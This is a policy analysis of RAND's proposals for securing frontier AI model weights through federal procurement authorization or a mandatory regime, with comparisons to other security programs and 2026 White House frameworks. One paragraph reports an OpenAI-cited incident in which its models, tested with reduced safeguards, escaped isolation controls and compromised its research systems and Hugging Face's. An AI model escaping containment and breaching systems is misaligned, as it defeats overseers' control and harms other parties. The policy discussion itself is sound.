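While the Defense Department decides how far Section 1513 reaches, RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) outlines another way to use the government's buying power. A developer would have to pass its own federal security review before agencies could use its models, even if it sold them through a cloud company that FedRAMP had already certified. The paper presents this as one of four options, alongside mandatory regulation, an industry-run certification and voluntary cooperation.

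Mitch and colleagues point out that approved clouds let developers serve agencies "without applying the full set of security controls to their internal development environments." Hosted models such as Claude illustrate this gap, which the proposed SecureAI Authorization is meant to address.

### How the authorization would work

The plan needs no new law. The White House budget office, OMB, would issue a memorandum extending its rules on secure software to frontier developers. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would then require every AI system bought through a federal contract to meet the new standard. An agency using Claude could no longer rely on Amazon's certification alone, because Anthropic would need an authorization too. OMB can issue a memorandum much faster than Congress can pass a law, but a later administration can withdraw it just as quickly.

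FedRAMP would get a new AI office, overseen by a board of senior technology officials from Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and other agencies. The process would have five steps:

1. The office sets an impact level, based on how agencies would use the model and how sensitive their data is.
2. The developer chooses an independent assessor with AI expertise, which tests its security.
3. The developer submits a system security plan and supporting documents.
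4. The office decides whether to authorize the developer.
5. The developer keeps scanning for weaknesses, reports incidents, and undergoes periodic audits. It also needs a reassessment after each major model update and a new authorization after a set period, such as two years.

A developer that did not meet the requirements would have to write a plan to correct the problem. If it didn't carry out the plan, the office could bar it from new federal work, revoke its authorization, warn other agencies or order another assessment, but could not impose fines.

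RAND gives examples of what each impact level might require, using the security levels from its earlier report on model weights:

| Impact level | Example of agency data | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Human resources records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| High | Secret and Top Secret intelligence | SL5 |

The levels in the last column depart sharply from FedRAMP because RAND designed them around the theft of weights. A developer at the Moderate level would need measures that FedRAMP's High baseline doesn't guarantee, such as hardware limits on outbound data.

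But the impact level still depends mostly on the agency's data. If agencies used a lab's best model only for personnel paperwork, the lab might need no more than SL3, and perhaps only SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs. A thief would get the same model however agencies used it. RAND's definitions of the impact levels include harm to national security, so an official could assign a higher level because a foreign state wanted the weights. Basing the level on the model's capabilities would be simpler.

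The High level has the opposite problem of being too strict. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but eight companies have since agreed to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. If officials enforced the example literally, they would probably have to remove those models or grant exceptions.

### What other industries taught RAND

Mitch and colleagues based their options on existing US security programs and 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They describe seven programs, although their table lists eight. These include FedRAMP and the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and classified contractors.

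Companies comply less when they check their own compliance. The health department at first relied mainly on self-assessments to enforce HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of organizations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. A similar pattern appeared among defense contractors in 2019.

Outside checks can fail too. In the payment card industry, independent researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. A program also needs enough staff to use the information it collects. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

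RAND found that regulators seldom use their harshest penalties and usually give a company time to fix the problem. They still need the power to act. Some electricity companies didn't fully follow their industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress made it possible to penalize them. Legal authority can also lapse, as it did in 2023 for the chemical facility program, which the government can no longer enforce.

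Another weakness of programs that rely on contracts is that a company can avoid the rules by giving up the work. This applies even to the program for classified contractors, which is probably the closest precedent for protecting weights because it guards secrets from foreign spies. One security manager told RAND that the program's detailed rules were easier to follow than vaguer ones, but others thought such rules were too rigid or encouraged companies to focus on formal compliance rather than security.

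These cases are better evidence about compliance than about security. RAND found too little public data on companies' security performance to conclude which kind of program works best. It also interviewed relatively few current AI lab employees, so it may have missed practical obstacles inside the labs.

### The mandatory alternative

RAND's strictest option, called SAFE-AI, would require an act of Congress. A regulator in the Commerce Department would set security rules for developers according to how much computing power they used to train a model. In RAND's example, the strictest tier starts at 10^26 calculations.

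| | Federal-use authorization | Mandatory regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Developers whose models agencies use | All developers of high-risk models |
| What sets the requirements | The agency's data and use of the model | Computing power used in training |
| Security goal | SL1 to SL5, depending on use | Roughly SL3 and SL4, including protection from state attackers |
| Who checks | An assessor the developer chooses | Government inspectors, in person and remotely |
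| Penetration testing | By outside firms | By government teams, for some developers |
| Strongest penalty | Loss of federal business | Large fines, or a halt to training or deployment |
| RAND's rating for security | Medium | High |
| RAND's rating for likely compliance | Medium | High |
| Burden on industry, in RAND's view | Medium | High |

The mandatory regime would do more to protect weights. Inspectors could visit the buildings, interview staff and compare the submitted security plan with what people do. Experts from the National Security Agency or CISA could test the developer's systems by attacking them as a foreign intelligence service might. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the developer would have to report a significant incident, including the theft of data, within 72 hours, even if it did not harm an agency's information.

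It would also cover models that no agency had bought. A lab might have to report its training runs to the regulator, so an unreleased model could have security requirements from the start. However, computing power is only a rough proxy for capability, and a lab that learned to train strong models with less computing power could fall into a lower tier.

RAND rates the federal-use option lower mainly because developers can decline to take part. This limits its coverage. It also limits how strict the requirements can be, because the government would lose access to useful models if too many developers opted out. A developer could also seek only a low level of authorization and accept less sensitive work.

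Coverage may be less of a problem than this rating suggests. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the maker of Grok have all pursued federal customers, so a purchasing rule would initially reach most of the best-known US labs. Pressure to weaken the requirements seems to be a more serious problem. As with Section 1513, a lab might well give up its federal income rather than rebuild its research network to meet SL5. Agencies would have their own reasons to ask for leniency, because they would lose the lab's products.

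As written, the federal-use plan's High level is stricter than anything in the mandatory regime, which aims for SL3 and SL4. Yet RAND says the mandatory regime sets the highest security bar. That claim makes sense only if one expects few developers to seek the High level or expects officials to relax it.

### What FedRAMP would have to change

The new office would be a bigger change than the phrase "extension of FedRAMP" suggests. An authorization meant to protect weights would need to name them, alongside federal customer data, in FedRAMP's rules on scope, the severity of weaknesses and incident reporting.

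RAND doesn't define the scope of its proposed authorization. It refers to a model's compromise "during development," which suggests that the review would include training clusters and research machines. But it doesn't say whether a lab would also have to protect backups, unreleased models and copies at partner clouds. FedRAMP would need a rule that covered every copy of a model that agencies use, including copies on machines with no connection to the government. Without one, lawyers would have the same reason to narrow the scope that they have under CMMC.

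The requirements would also have to address a stronger attacker than NIST's High baseline does. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's earlier report with SP 800-53 and four other sets of standards or guidance. They found no detailed standard for several, including monitoring how people and software interact with weights, testing defenses with automated attempts to steal the weights, and maintaining four independent layers of security.

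No standard exists yet for assessors to judge labs against consistently. RAND suggests using its own security levels until NIST writes something better, though it doesn't consider them a complete standard. RAND also worries that NIST's consultations may be too slow for the AI industry, and NIST's slow progress on its AI overlays supports that concern.

Assessors would need access to the research machines and enough expertise to test them. RAND's proposal would accredit firms specifically for AI work, which should help with expertise. But the developer would still choose its assessor, so the incentive problem in the GCC High review would remain. A commercial firm's tests of SL5 defenses would also be a poor substitute for an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

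The voluntary option in RAND's report contains a solution, since it would give labs access to government penetration testers and employee vetting programs. OMB could require a government penetration test for the Moderate and High authorizations without adopting the whole mandatory regime. A lab would then have to withstand a skilled attack that its own contractor hadn't designed.

Staffing might be easier than it first appears, because there are few frontier developers. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on GCC High before ending its first review. If reviewing a lab took three times as long, ten labs would need 14,400 hours, or about seven or eight people working full time for a year. That is roughly a third of FedRAMP's current staff, but paying them would be a small expense for a government that buys so much AI. Recruiting people who understand both espionage and large training clusters would be harder.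 Labs also release models every few months, so requiring reassessment after every major update could multiply the work.

The larger obstacle is that FedRAMP now treats granting an authorization to operate as the agencies' job, while RAND's plan gives that decision to FedRAMP's program office. SecureAI would also require FedRAMP to make harder judgments about companies whose products agencies want quickly.

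Earlier reforms haven't ended the delays in federal security authorizations, despite more than a decade of attention to the problem. *Outpaced*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, attributes the delays to legal authorities, competing incentives and governance structures as well as the authorization process itself. An AI office operating under the same arrangements would probably face some of the same delays.

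### Other proposals and the industry's position

There seem to be few other detailed plans to extend FedRAMP to developers, and no lab appears to have replied publicly to RAND's. The nearest alternative is RAND's industry-led option, which would reuse SP 800-53 without relying on federal procurement. A consortium would combine those controls with RAND's measures for protecting weights, accredit outside auditors and publish each model's certification status, which would be an advantage over CMMC. However, developers would help write the standard and could choose not to join, and RAND rates the option medium-low on both security and likely compliance.

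*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead bases requirements on how dangerous a model is. It proposes hazard levels modeled on the categories the government uses for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at major banks. Under RAND's proposal, a powerful model could face a low requirement because an agency used it for routine work, and hazard levels would avoid that problem. Examiners inside the companies would also have more regular access than an assessor who visits once a year. But the proposed levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the government would still have to decide what protection against theft each level required.

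Congress also has a broader bill to consider, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI*. These measures could help protect weights if the tests included the developer's own network. Testing only whether a model can hack other computers would reveal little about how well the developer protects the model's weights.

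OpenAI has endorsed some form of legal duty, writing in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) that governments should require frontier developers "to secure the systems they control." It cited an incident in which its own models, during tests with reduced safeguards, escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is a strong argument for reviewing research machines. It also suggests that an assessor should examine what a model could do from inside the network as well as what an intruder could do from outside.

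But a lab can support a general duty without supporting RAND's plan. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites existing voluntary commitments and model evaluations by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as building blocks. Those evaluations mainly concern what a model can do. Labs could accept a federal testing program much more easily than one that limited how many researchers could read the weights.

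### The 2026 White House framework

The White House has since created a framework for frontier models, but its published terms set no requirements for how developers protect their own copies of the models. The framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2. The order says US policy is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries." Its framework is a voluntary process for identifying models with advanced cyber capabilities and giving the government early access to them.

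Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies as a "covered frontier model," and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The cybersecurity, insider-risk and confidentiality requirements for that access protect what the developer shares with the government, but they don't require the developer to secure its training cluster or research machines. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licenses or permits for new models.

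The full framework might contain more, but the administration has kept it secret. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that officials had finalized the framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) examined what it left unclear. A customer therefore can't judge from a lab's participation how well the lab protects its weights.

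The framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This may weaken a program meant to find dangerous cyber capabilities, but it makes little difference to theft, since anyone can already download those models' weights.

The government could still use the framework to improve on RAND's plan. If the National Security Agency has identified a model as unusually capable, OMB could require stronger protection for every copy before agencies buy it, regardless of what data they plan to give it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that federal purchasing power could make it hard for leading developers to refuse to join the voluntary framework. That purchasing power could also support a security requirement, though the order does not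 create one.

In September, six companies also signed a White House pledge called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories promised independent audits, internal controls and a board-level committee to review progress. The controls concern a model's capabilities, its alignment and whether it hacks other systems. An auditor could also examine how a company protects its weights, but the reported terms don't require this. The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding."
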